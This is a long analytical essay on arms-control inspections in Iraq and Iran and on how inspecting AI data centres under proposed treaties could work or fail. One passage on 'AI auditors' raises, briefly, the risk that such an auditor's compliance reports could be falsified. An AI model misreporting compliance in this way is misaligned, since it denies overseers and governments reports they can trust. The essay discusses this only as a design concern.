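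The second test, the security requirement, is that A must still prefer the deal to war after inspections have taught it things that would help it fight. Suppose inspectors would detect 60% of attempts, but what they learned would raise A's expected result from a war from 70 to 78. A would then accept no less than 78, and B would accept no less than the 25 or so it could expect from expelling the inspectors and openly trying for the weapon. Together they would need 103, but there is only 100 to share. If the inspections raised A's result only to 71, the two would need 96 and could agree.

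Two states cannot agree on inspections when the least openness that would satisfy one is more than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspectors learned only whether the inspected state was cheating, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon.

The two tests are hardest to pass together when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look in more places. The difficulty also depends on what other secrets those places hold. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in dockyards where spies could count them, but they did not agree on limits for air or land forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on bombers. Britain feared that inspectors would discover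 how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The model treats each government as a single decision-maker and gives little weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), makes domestic politics central and argues that leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman's historical cases show that the trade-off existed in some very large arms races, but they are weaker evidence that it alone prevented agreement.

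### What inspectors found and destroyed in Iraq

In April 1991, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, offering Iraq an end to sanctions if it disarmed under international supervision. The council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and assigned the IAEA to deal with its nuclear programme. Iraq agreed to inspections "anytime anywhere".

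Iraq began by lying about its weapons programmes. Iraqi weapons scientists recommended declaring everything, since the inspectors would have free access and the programmes were too big to hide. Hussein Kamil, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, overruled them and ordered that Iraq declare only what outsiders already knew, Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist at the University of Oslo, said in a lecture. Within months inspectors had photographed trucks carrying away equipment whose only use was in a nuclear weapons programme. In September 1991 a team found documents proving that the programme existed, and armed Iraqis held the team in a car park for days until the Security Council issued an ultimatum. A tip from American intelligence had led the inspectors to the site, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*.

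Despite the obstruction, UNSCOM's inspectors destroyed 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making it (UNSCOM, 1998). They also uncovered the biological weapons programme and destroyed its main factory, Al-Hakam. By 1997 the inspectors were confident that the weapons were gone, according to New Lines Magazine, but in 1998 UNSCOM was still trying to verify what Iraq said it had destroyed on its own.

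### How American intelligence used the inspections

UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq depended on national intelligence services for tips, equipment and some of the experts. But at the same time, the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

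Some of the spying is well established. The Washington Post's *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999) reports that the United States intermittently monitored coded radio messages among the people closest to Saddam for nearly three years. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept such messages. The account of a second operation comes from unnamed American officials. They said that American technicians hid antennas in a system UNSCOM installed in 1996 to send pictures from its remote cameras to Baghdad, and that the antennas picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their units. Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes both operations.

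The most serious and least certain allegation came from Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector. He said that a team with nine CIA officers was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News noted that Ritter did not offer proof of all his claims.

People involved also disagreed about who controlled the eavesdropping. In a press report kept by Global Policy Forum, Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, said the UN had run it. Ritter agreed about the early years but said the United States took it over in the spring of 1998. American officials told Time that they had spied only to help the inspectors. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus, denied that UNSCOM had facilitated any spying, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

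The American defence would not have reassured Saddam, even if it was sincere. Iraq's Special Security Organization both concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so anyone intercepting its messages to learn where documents were being moved could also hear something useful to an assassin. Inspecting Saddam's palaces posed the same problem, because they were large enough to hide weapons work and he lived in them.

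In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating, and in December the inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Detailed press reports of spying appeared in the following months, too late to have caused the break, although Iraq had suspected espionage for years. The reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. The Arms Control Association wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and in 1999 the UN replaced UNSCOM with a new body. UN weapons inspectors did not work in Iraq under the disarmament mandate again until November 2002.

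### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had failed to declare. The undeclared weapons had included two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to an account published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Soldiers blew up missiles and buried the pieces in the desert. When Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992, it had no good way to prove it. Iraq later told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records because it did not foresee having to prove the destruction to anybody.

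Iraq then made matters worse by inventing details. It claimed in a document that 15 missile warheads had reached a site called Nibai on July 8, 1991, and that soldiers had destroyed them there the next day. Aerial photographs from July 9 showed no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also coached witnesses for six years to support a false date for the destruction of some missile launchers. It had destroyed the launchers, but by its later account it did so three months after that date.

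*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why a government with little left to hide might behave like this. Continued denial kept sanctions in place, but each new confession also made their removal less likely, because it proved that earlier declarations had been false. Iraqi leaders argued over this in 1995, when UNSCOM confronted them with evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to settle the matter by admitting it. Kamil warned that an admission would reopen every other file. They compromised on an account that hardly anyone could believe, admitting that Iraq had made large quantities of biological agents but denying that it had put them into weapons.

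That August, Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Iraq, unsure what he would reveal, put boxes of documents it had been hiding in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. The disclosure persuaded Western governments that Iraq confessed only when caught and was probably hiding more. In 2004, the CIA concluded that Iraq had genuinely been trying to reveal what it had hidden.

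The government also had trouble making its own people cooperate. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers spent hours pleading with officials to believe that an order to help the inspectors was real. Some employees hid documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Senior officials doubted Saddam when he said Iraq had no weapons, and Saddam repeatedly asked them to confirm that nobody had restarted a programme. Unlike the state in the model, Iraq had no single decision-maker who knew whether the country was cheating.

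Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, accepts much of this account but thinks it blames Iraqi disorder too much. He argues that Iraq stopped making concessions because it came to believe that the United States would never lift sanctions, whatever Iraq did. Iraq had good grounds for this belief, since Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

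Coe and Vaynman claim that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and war would have been avoided. That seems too strong. The danger explains Iraq's physical obstruction well, because almost all the visits it blocked were to places like palaces and security offices. It does not explain Iraq's false declarations, which began before the searches of palaces and mostly concerned weapons that no longer existed. Braut-Hegghammer and Pauly explain these better. An older theory holds that Iraq kept its disarmament ambiguous to frighten Iran, but Koblentz found no evidence for it and Pauly found nothing new in its favour.

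Whatever the reasons, Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this judgement later helped make the case for the 2003 invasion.

### Iran's refusal after the strikes

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers avoided some of Iraq's difficulties. Inspectors got extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants but no routine access to military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack. After the United States left in 2018, Iran exceeded the agreement's limits and cut back monitoring.

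On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States joined on June 22, and the war ended after 12 days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attack began, but they never got there. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

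A second war began on February 28, 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command posts, air defences and missile sites. That November, Iran was still refusing access to the bombed nuclear sites. It told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening more attacks, especially on nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also said it would fully resume its obligations once legal and practical conditions allowed.

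The IAEA answered that its inspectors could return at short notice and urged Iran to consider gradual steps. The agency called its lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern". The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that the agency saw no technical obstacle to visiting the sites. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

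Iran has good reason to fear that an inspection would help an attacker. A visit to a bombed site would show what survived and perhaps where the uranium is. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA should check such a stock every month, but it has not done so for about a year and a half. Western governments also have good reason to worry, since a government secretly preparing a bomb would give the same excuse for refusing inspections.

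Iranian officials have also accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel before the 2025 attack. The attackers did bomb sites that the agency had inspected, and its reports described how many centrifuges were in them and how much uranium Iran had. But those reports circulated widely, and the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow had been known for years, after an exiled opposition group exposed Natanz and Western governments exposed Fordow. No public evidence shows that confidential inspection data guided a strike. In its November 2026 letter, Iran made a narrower complaint. It objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to prevent information from being "disclosed, misused or exploited".

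The strikes on Iran harmed inspection even if nobody leaked anything. Iran had let inspectors into its main plants, however grudgingly, and those plants were bombed anyway. Other governments may conclude that inspections offer little protection. The counterargument is that Iran lost its protection by cheating, and that a fully compliant state would have been safer. The strikes came one day after the board's finding, so the record is not enough to show which explanation is right.

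Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, argues that an international AI inspectorate would need access to data centres and a reputation for neutrality. The IAEA arguably had comparable access and a similar reputation to a large extent, and few people doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but this did not prevent a war. Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) had already pointed out that the agency cannot punish anyone. It reports to the Security Council and to governments, which decide what to do.

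### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

An AI data centre holds several kinds of secret in one building:

| What an inspector might learn | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it |
| Algorithms | Train similar models with fewer chips |
| Customers and their data | Identify military projects or steal commercial secrets |
| Location, power supply and cooling | Plan sabotage or an air strike |

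Model weights are the easiest to steal, because a model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive. They are also fairly easy to protect from inspectors, who can do much of their work without touching a computer. Algorithms are harder to protect, because an expert who sees how a company trains its models could remember the main idea without copying anything, and an inspectorate would need such experts. The nuclear inspections in Iraq raised a similar problem, since nearly all the weapons specialists on the teams had worked with secret weapons technology for their own governments.

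Large data centres and their power lines are visible to satellites, but smaller data centres are easier to miss. MIRI's draft would bring all but the smallest clusters into monitored facilities, so the parties would have a nearly complete list of where each other's chips are. The draft also allows attacks as a last resort, so members would be revealing these locations to the governments most likely to bomb them.

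Some limits on AI would need little inspection. A very large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. Brundage thinks the supply of chips is easier to monitor than the supply of nuclear material, because it depends on so few companies. A treaty capping the construction of giant data centres might therefore rely mostly on satellites and sales records.

A limit on what existing chips compute is much harder to check. The same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and nothing visible from outside the building reliably shows which it is doing. A large cluster could exceed MIRI's training limit within days, so a monthly visit like the IAEA's would come too late. Brundage adds that a company might switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its research, and that some dangerous changes could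 take hours or less. Monitoring would have to be nearly continuous, inside buildings that hold many other secrets, so this kind of limit does badly on both of Coe and Vaynman's tests.

Negotiators could exempt military data centres, as the Iran agreement largely exempted military bases. This would make a deal easier to accept, but it would leave a much larger gap in controls on AI than it did in controls on Iran. A military data centre with enough chips could carry out the whole forbidden training run, while a military base cannot make a bomb without enriched uranium.

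### Inspections that reveal less

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. For one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both sides knew that narrower inspections could miss some violations, but they accepted this because a violation large enough to matter would probably still be detected.

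An inspection of an AI developer could be designed to reveal only the answers to a few agreed questions. To let inspectors check a training run, for instance, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the data, code and model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random. A sealed computer inside the developer's building would repeat the training for those intervals and report only whether the results matched the fingerprints. The weights and algorithms would never leave the building.

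Inspectors can use this method to confirm that a declared run happened as described, but not to find a run on chips the developer never declared. For that, they would also need a reliable count of chips and some way to account for how each one was used over time. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different numbers, and inspectors would have to tell these differences from cheating.

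A simpler method would limit the data connections between groups of chips. Large training runs usually need chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions needs much less. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing what the chips compute. But developers are getting better at training models over slow connections, so a limit that worked one year might not work the next.

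Developers could also use chips that encrypt data during a calculation and certify which program is running. Such chips are already on sale, which makes this the most mature of these methods, but manufacturers did not design them to resist a government that controls the building and wants to cheat. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, and they could use those keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips too. A state inspecting a rival would have to assume the rival could do at least as much.

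The whole system is less ready than its parts. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. Work on physical inspection, honest reporting, monitoring at scale and preventing leaks through signals such as power use had either not started or was behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to monitoring about 99% of the world's AI compute in roughly three years, which would be fast even for governments that trusted each other.

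### Trust in inspectors and their equipment

Plan A describes its monitoring as "trustless", meaning neither government has to believe the other's promises. Rival powers would install devices in each other's data centres, and cheating would show up in the measurements. Friedman objected in July 2026 that the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the bodies that settle disputes, and each side's initial declaration of how much compute it has. Each side would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for espionage.

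Friedman is right about the list, though Plan A could shorten it. Under Plan A developers would publish their algorithms, so inspectors could not steal those. Satellite images, factory records and power use can all help check a declaration. The remaining problem is mostly the monitoring device itself. The United States hid its antennas in Iraq in equipment that UNSCOM had installed for a legitimate purpose. A Chinese monitoring device in an American data centre would raise the same suspicion. American engineers would want to take it apart, but the Chinese would want it sealed to prevent tampering.

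Arms control specialists have a partial answer to the risk that inspection equipment will spy on the host. The inspecting side builds several identical devices, and the host chooses at random which one to install and which to dismantle and examine. The host's engineers would very probably find a hidden transmitter if every device had one, so long as they know what to look for. This reduces the trust each side needs in the hardware, but someone still has to guard the installed device for years, and the examination may miss a cleverly designed flaw in a chip.

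AI might eventually help with inspections. Brundage suggests that "AI auditors" could check details that human inspectors cannot keep up with, but notes that nobody knows how well this would work. An AI auditor could in principle read everything in a data centre, report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had seen. Both governments would have to be convinced that the auditor's reports were accurate and that nobody had built in a way to falsify them.

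Friedman would start smaller, with limited access to declared civilian data centres, joint tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, and concessions that either side could reverse. This would not enforce a ban on superintelligence, because military projects and hidden clusters would go unchecked. But it would let the two governments find out whether inspectors could visit a data centre without stealing from it, while a failure would do relatively little harm.

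## Sanctions and war on suspicion

Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed, so it stayed under UN sanctions for almost thirteen years, until the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Sanctions and war are the harshest ways to enforce controls on another state. Both hurt Iraqis badly, though the best-known figure for the harm caused by the sanctions is almost certainly false.

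### The half-million figure

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on August 6, 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food and paid for it by selling oil, which the sanctions stopped. In 1995, researchers working under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed households in Baghdad and suggested that sanctions had caused 567,000 child deaths. In 1996, a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then American ambassador to the UN, about half a million dead children, and she answered that "the price is worth it".

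In 1999 a much larger survey seemed to confirm the figure. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, surveyed about 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq, using interviewers from the Iraqi health service. Deaths before age five appeared to have risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF's director said 500,000 fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

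*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) showed that this rise almost certainly never happened. Three large surveys after the invasion, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, also asked women for full histories of their births and their children's deaths. All three found a death rate of around 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s, with only a slight increase around 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 results to get sanctions lifted, either by pressuring the interviewers or by changing the data afterwards. The 1995 survey was also unreliable. When researchers returned to Baghdad with foreign supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths it had recorded, and some had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

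GICJ, an advocacy group, rejects this conclusion in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. The case for manipulation rests on comparing surveys, since Dyson and Cetorelli cannot say at what stage anyone altered the data. The organisers of the 2004 survey also suspected that mothers were leaving out dead children, and sent interviewers back to every household. But under-reporting would have had to hide a doubling of child deaths in three separate surveys. Dyson's *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006) defended the UNICEF survey and estimated 670,000 to 880,000 excess child deaths from 1991 to 2003. His *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009) reversed that view after two new surveys showed no sharp rise in child deaths.

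Tony Blair, who had taken Britain into the war, later used the same false figure to defend the invasion. He told an official inquiry in 2010 that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 to 40 because the invasion removed Saddam, but according to the later surveys it had already been about 40 before the invasion.

Child deaths probably did increase. A working group for the UN's inquiry into its Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, estimated 45,000 to 68,000 excess child deaths from 1991 to 1996. The lower figure is based on the assumption that mortality would otherwise have stayed at its 1980s level, and the higher one on the assumption that it would have slowly fallen. Both rely on a census with serious errors and include deaths from the 1991 war, which wrecked water and power systems.

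The evidence of hardship is better than the evidence on deaths. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, the programme reversed a worsening food crisis and probably reduced deaths from malnutrition. The Security Council approved it in April 1995, but long negotiations with Baghdad delayed the first food deliveries until March 1997. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry analysis which found that health funding fell by 90% in the 1990s. However, real income per head had already fallen by 57% between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran, so sanctions cannot account for all of Iraq's poverty.

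Rationing probably prevented much worse harm. *Economic Sanctions Affecting Household Food and Nutrition Security* summarises a field study from the early 1990s that found stagnant wages and steeply rising prices, but also a ration system that was "remarkably comprehensive, equitable, efficient, and reliable". The same embargo might have caused starvation in a country with a weaker state.

The sanctions also achieved more than the governments enforcing them realised. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, confirmed that the chemical stockpile was gone and found that Iraq's ability to restart a nuclear programme had decayed since 1991. Charles Duelfer, who then led the group, also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, so lifting the sanctions without other controls would have been risky.

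### How the weapons claims reached the Security Council

Inspectors had been out of Iraq since December 1998. American and British agencies had little recent information, and they remembered being surprised in 1991 by how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had got.

The nuclear claim depended heavily on Iraq's attempt in 2001 to buy tens of thousands of tubes made from a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA argued that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and pointed out that Iraq had long used tubes of the same size and alloy in artillery rockets. The CIA replied that Iraq was demanding more precision than a rocket needed.

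The most vivid claim about biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He had gone to Germany in 1999 to seek asylum and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in factories mounted on trucks. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports but would not let American intelligence officers question him. In 2002 a German official warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be making it up. Senior CIA officials later disagreed about who had heard the warning.

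In September 2002 Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies produced it in about three weeks. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but accepted on other grounds that the programme had restarted. The public version left out many of the qualifications and did not name the agencies that disagreed. Congress authorised the use of force less than two weeks after the agencies finished the estimate.

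UN inspectors returned that November, and their findings should have lowered confidence in these claims. By March 7, 2003, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Iraqi records supported the explanation that the tubes were for rockets, and the documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries.

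Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, was more guarded. His inspectors had found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq had begun to destroy the missiles. They had not found any factories on trucks. Days after Secretary of State Colin Powell described those factories to the Security Council, inspectors visited a site Curveball had named and found a wall where trucks were supposed to drive in. But Iraq still could not account for old stocks of anthrax and nerve agent. About two weeks before the invasion began, Blix said that resolving the remaining questions would take months.

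### Error, pressure or a calculated gamble

Inquiries in both countries found serious intelligence failures. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the underlying intelligence did not support most of the estimate's main judgements. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Neither inquiry found that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions. In Britain, Lord Butler's committee (2004) found no deliberate distortion, but said the government's public dossier had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified.

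Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that analysts were wrong but reasonable to conclude that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had built such weapons before, used chemical ones, lied about them and obstructed inspectors, and hardly anyone imagined that it might do all that and then disarm. Analysts interpreted ambiguous evidence in light of their belief that Iraq was still armed, and did not notice how much their conclusions depended on it. Jervis thought better analysis would have produced a less certain estimate, though probably not the opposite one. He doubted that political pressure explained the error, because countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had the weapons, and American analysts resisted the White House's claims of close ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

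Chaim Kaufmann put more blame on politicians. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), he argued that the Bush administration exaggerated the threat by controlling which intelligence became public, and that the press and the opposition failed to correct it. The order of events supports him. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported after a visit to Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". In August, more than a month before the estimate existed, Vice President Dick Cheney declared that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

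The two explanations mostly concern different mistakes. Jervis explains well why so many governments thought Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. But France and Germany shared much of that suspicion and still opposed the invasion, so the mistaken belief was not enough to cause a war. Kaufmann is more convincing on why the public was told of a near-certain nuclear danger, and why the inspectors' findings changed so little in Washington. The inquiries found no pressure on analysts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Robb and Silberman had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. John Chilcot's British inquiry did examine this, and concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements with unjustified certainty and that war had not been a last resort.

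Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that a rational government will sometimes attack a state that has stopped building weapons, even without bad analysis or dishonesty. *Known Unknowns* (2014) models a state that might secretly be building a weapon and a rival that can attack before it finishes. If the rival could see everything, a credible threat of attack would deter the project and there would be no war. If it can't, the first state has some temptation to build in secret. The rival then has some reason to attack even when it sees nothing, because a policy of never attacking without proof would encourage secret building. In the model, this kind of preventive war, meant to stop an opponent from gaining a capability later, is more likely when the weapon would shift power a great deal and the attacker expects to lose little by fighting.

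The model describes Washington's reasoning in 2003 quite well, but it takes the expected cost of the war as given. The administration expected a short war at fairly low cost, and much of the catastrophe came from that mistake. The model also doesn't explain why the administration refused to wait a few more months while inspectors were in Iraq, making a secret nuclear project harder to run.

### What the invasion cost

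Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely because researchers counted different things. Iraq Body Count, a project based in Britain, counts violent civilian deaths recorded in press, hospital and official reports, so it misses unrecorded deaths. For the Iraq Family Health Survey, the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization asked households about violent deaths. Burnham and colleagues (2006), in the Lancet, and Hagopian and colleagues (2013), in PLOS Medicine, estimated excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the pre-war rate, including those from illness.

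| Estimate | Method | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Documented violent deaths of civilians | Since March 2003 | About 190,000 to 210,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 households, violent deaths | March 2003 to June 2006 | 151,000 (104,000 to 223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | 1,849 households, excess deaths | March 2003 to July 2006 | 655,000 (393,000 to 943,000) |
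| Hagopian and colleagues | 2,000 households, excess deaths | March 2003 to mid-2011 | 405,000 (48,000 to 751,000) |

The Lancet figure is the least reliable. It is about four times the Family Health Survey's for nearly the same period, and non-violent deaths explain little of the gap, because the Lancet study attributed over 90% of the deaths to violence. The American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic details of the method. A toll of several hundred thousand over the whole conflict fits the other evidence better. About 4,500 American troops also died.

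The Congressional Research Service counted about $815 billion in American war funding for Iraq up to 2014. In 2023, Brown University's Costs of War project estimated the cost at $2.9 trillion, including the later fighting in Syria, interest, and veterans' care up to 2050.

The most likely alternative to the war was continued sanctions with inspectors back in the country. Saddam would have kept killing opponents, and the sanctions would have kept hurting civilians. The invasion ended both and removed any chance that he would rebuild his arsenal, but the inspectors were already reducing that chance at a tiny fraction of the war's cost.

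### How strong a suspicion has to be

A warning sign can appear for most of the states that are secretly building a forbidden weapon and still flag more innocent states than guilty ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 suspected states are building the weapon, and that suspicious evidence turns up for 90% of them and for 20% of the 900 innocent states. The evidence then flags 90 guilty states and 180 innocent ones, so only one in three flagged states is guilty.

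A second, independent piece of evidence with the same error rates would raise the chance of guilt to 69%, since it would flag 81 of those cheaters and 36 of those innocent states. A second report from the same informant would add almost nothing, which is one reason the hundred or so reports from Curveball were worth much less than they seemed. If inspectors would catch 60% of the flagged cheaters, an inspection that found nothing would lower a flagged country's chance of guilt from one in three to one in six.

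Whether one in three is enough to justify an attack depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the chance of guilt, L the loss from leaving a guilty state alone, and C the loss from attacking an innocent one. Attacking has the lower expected loss if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If there is a one in three chance that a suspect state is cheating, a government should attack only if missing a cheater is more than twice as bad as attacking an innocent state. If missing a cheater is ten times as bad, the government should attack whenever the chance of cheating is above about 9%. In the example, 10% of states cheat, so the government would attack a suspect before it had collected any evidence.

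The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Cheney wanted to treat even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. In the example, 10 of the 730 states with no suspicious evidence against them are cheaters, so each has a 1.4% chance of being guilty. A government with a 1% threshold would attack those states too, so its intelligence would no longer affect the decision. The example leaves out other choices that real governments have, such as waiting or sending more inspectors, and the effect of an attack on the target's later behaviour.

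### The Osirak strike and what Iraq did next

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for bombs. Many people regard the strike as a success because the reactor never started and Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses Iraqi sources that became available after 2003, is more critical of the attack. Before it, Iraqi scientists had been exploring routes to a weapon without a clear order to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret because it was under international safeguards and French technicians would have worked there. After the attack, Saddam set up a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. The scientists turned to enriching uranium, which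 was slower and harder, but by 1991 they were close to being able to build a bomb, and inspectors had not noticed.

Hal Brands and David Palkki took Israel's fears more seriously in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011). Using captured Iraqi records, they found that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons before the strike, partly so that he could fight Israel with conventional forces without fearing a nuclear attack. He might therefore have ordered a weapons programme anyway. The strike also forced Iraq onto the slower route, as Braut-Hegghammer accepts. After Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria is not known to have tried again.

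There is good evidence that the strike made Iraq's weapons effort larger and harder to detect, but it's much less clear that it brought Iraq closer to a bomb. Sanctions, inspections and war eventually stopped the programme, and a government planning a similar strike today could not count on all three.

### Force on "credible evidence" in an AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a draft treaty from MIRI that would allow preventive force. Article XII lets a member act when there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or imminently intends to. The permitted actions include sabotaging software, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Other members agree not to retaliate.

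The draft has safeguards that the 2003 invasion lacked. Inspectors can visit a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council. Except in emergencies, members must then try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before attacking. An attacker must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the threat as a pretext for regime change or permanent occupation. Under these rules, a government in 2003 might have bombed some sites in Iraq that held no weapons, but it could not lawfully have overthrown Saddam.

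The weak point of Article XII is that a member may attack before anyone else has reviewed its evidence. The article also does not say how likely guilt must be. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it works by consensus and the article does not exclude the attacker from the decision, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues also cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent. Iraq was obstructing inspectors, but by Duelfer's account it had no stockpiles left.

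Informants would matter even more than they did in Iraq, because satellites can't see research. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum, and its commentary suggests that states could also pay them. Both would encourage honest insiders to take a serious risk, but they would also attract people like Curveball, who had a strong interest in being useful to the country considering his asylum claim. The draft also suggests borrowing intelligence agencies' rule that nobody may pass on shared information without the supplying agency's permission. This rule protects sources, but it could also keep the other side from learning that three reports came from one person. Before any use of force, inspectors from both the United States and China should be able to question the source directly.

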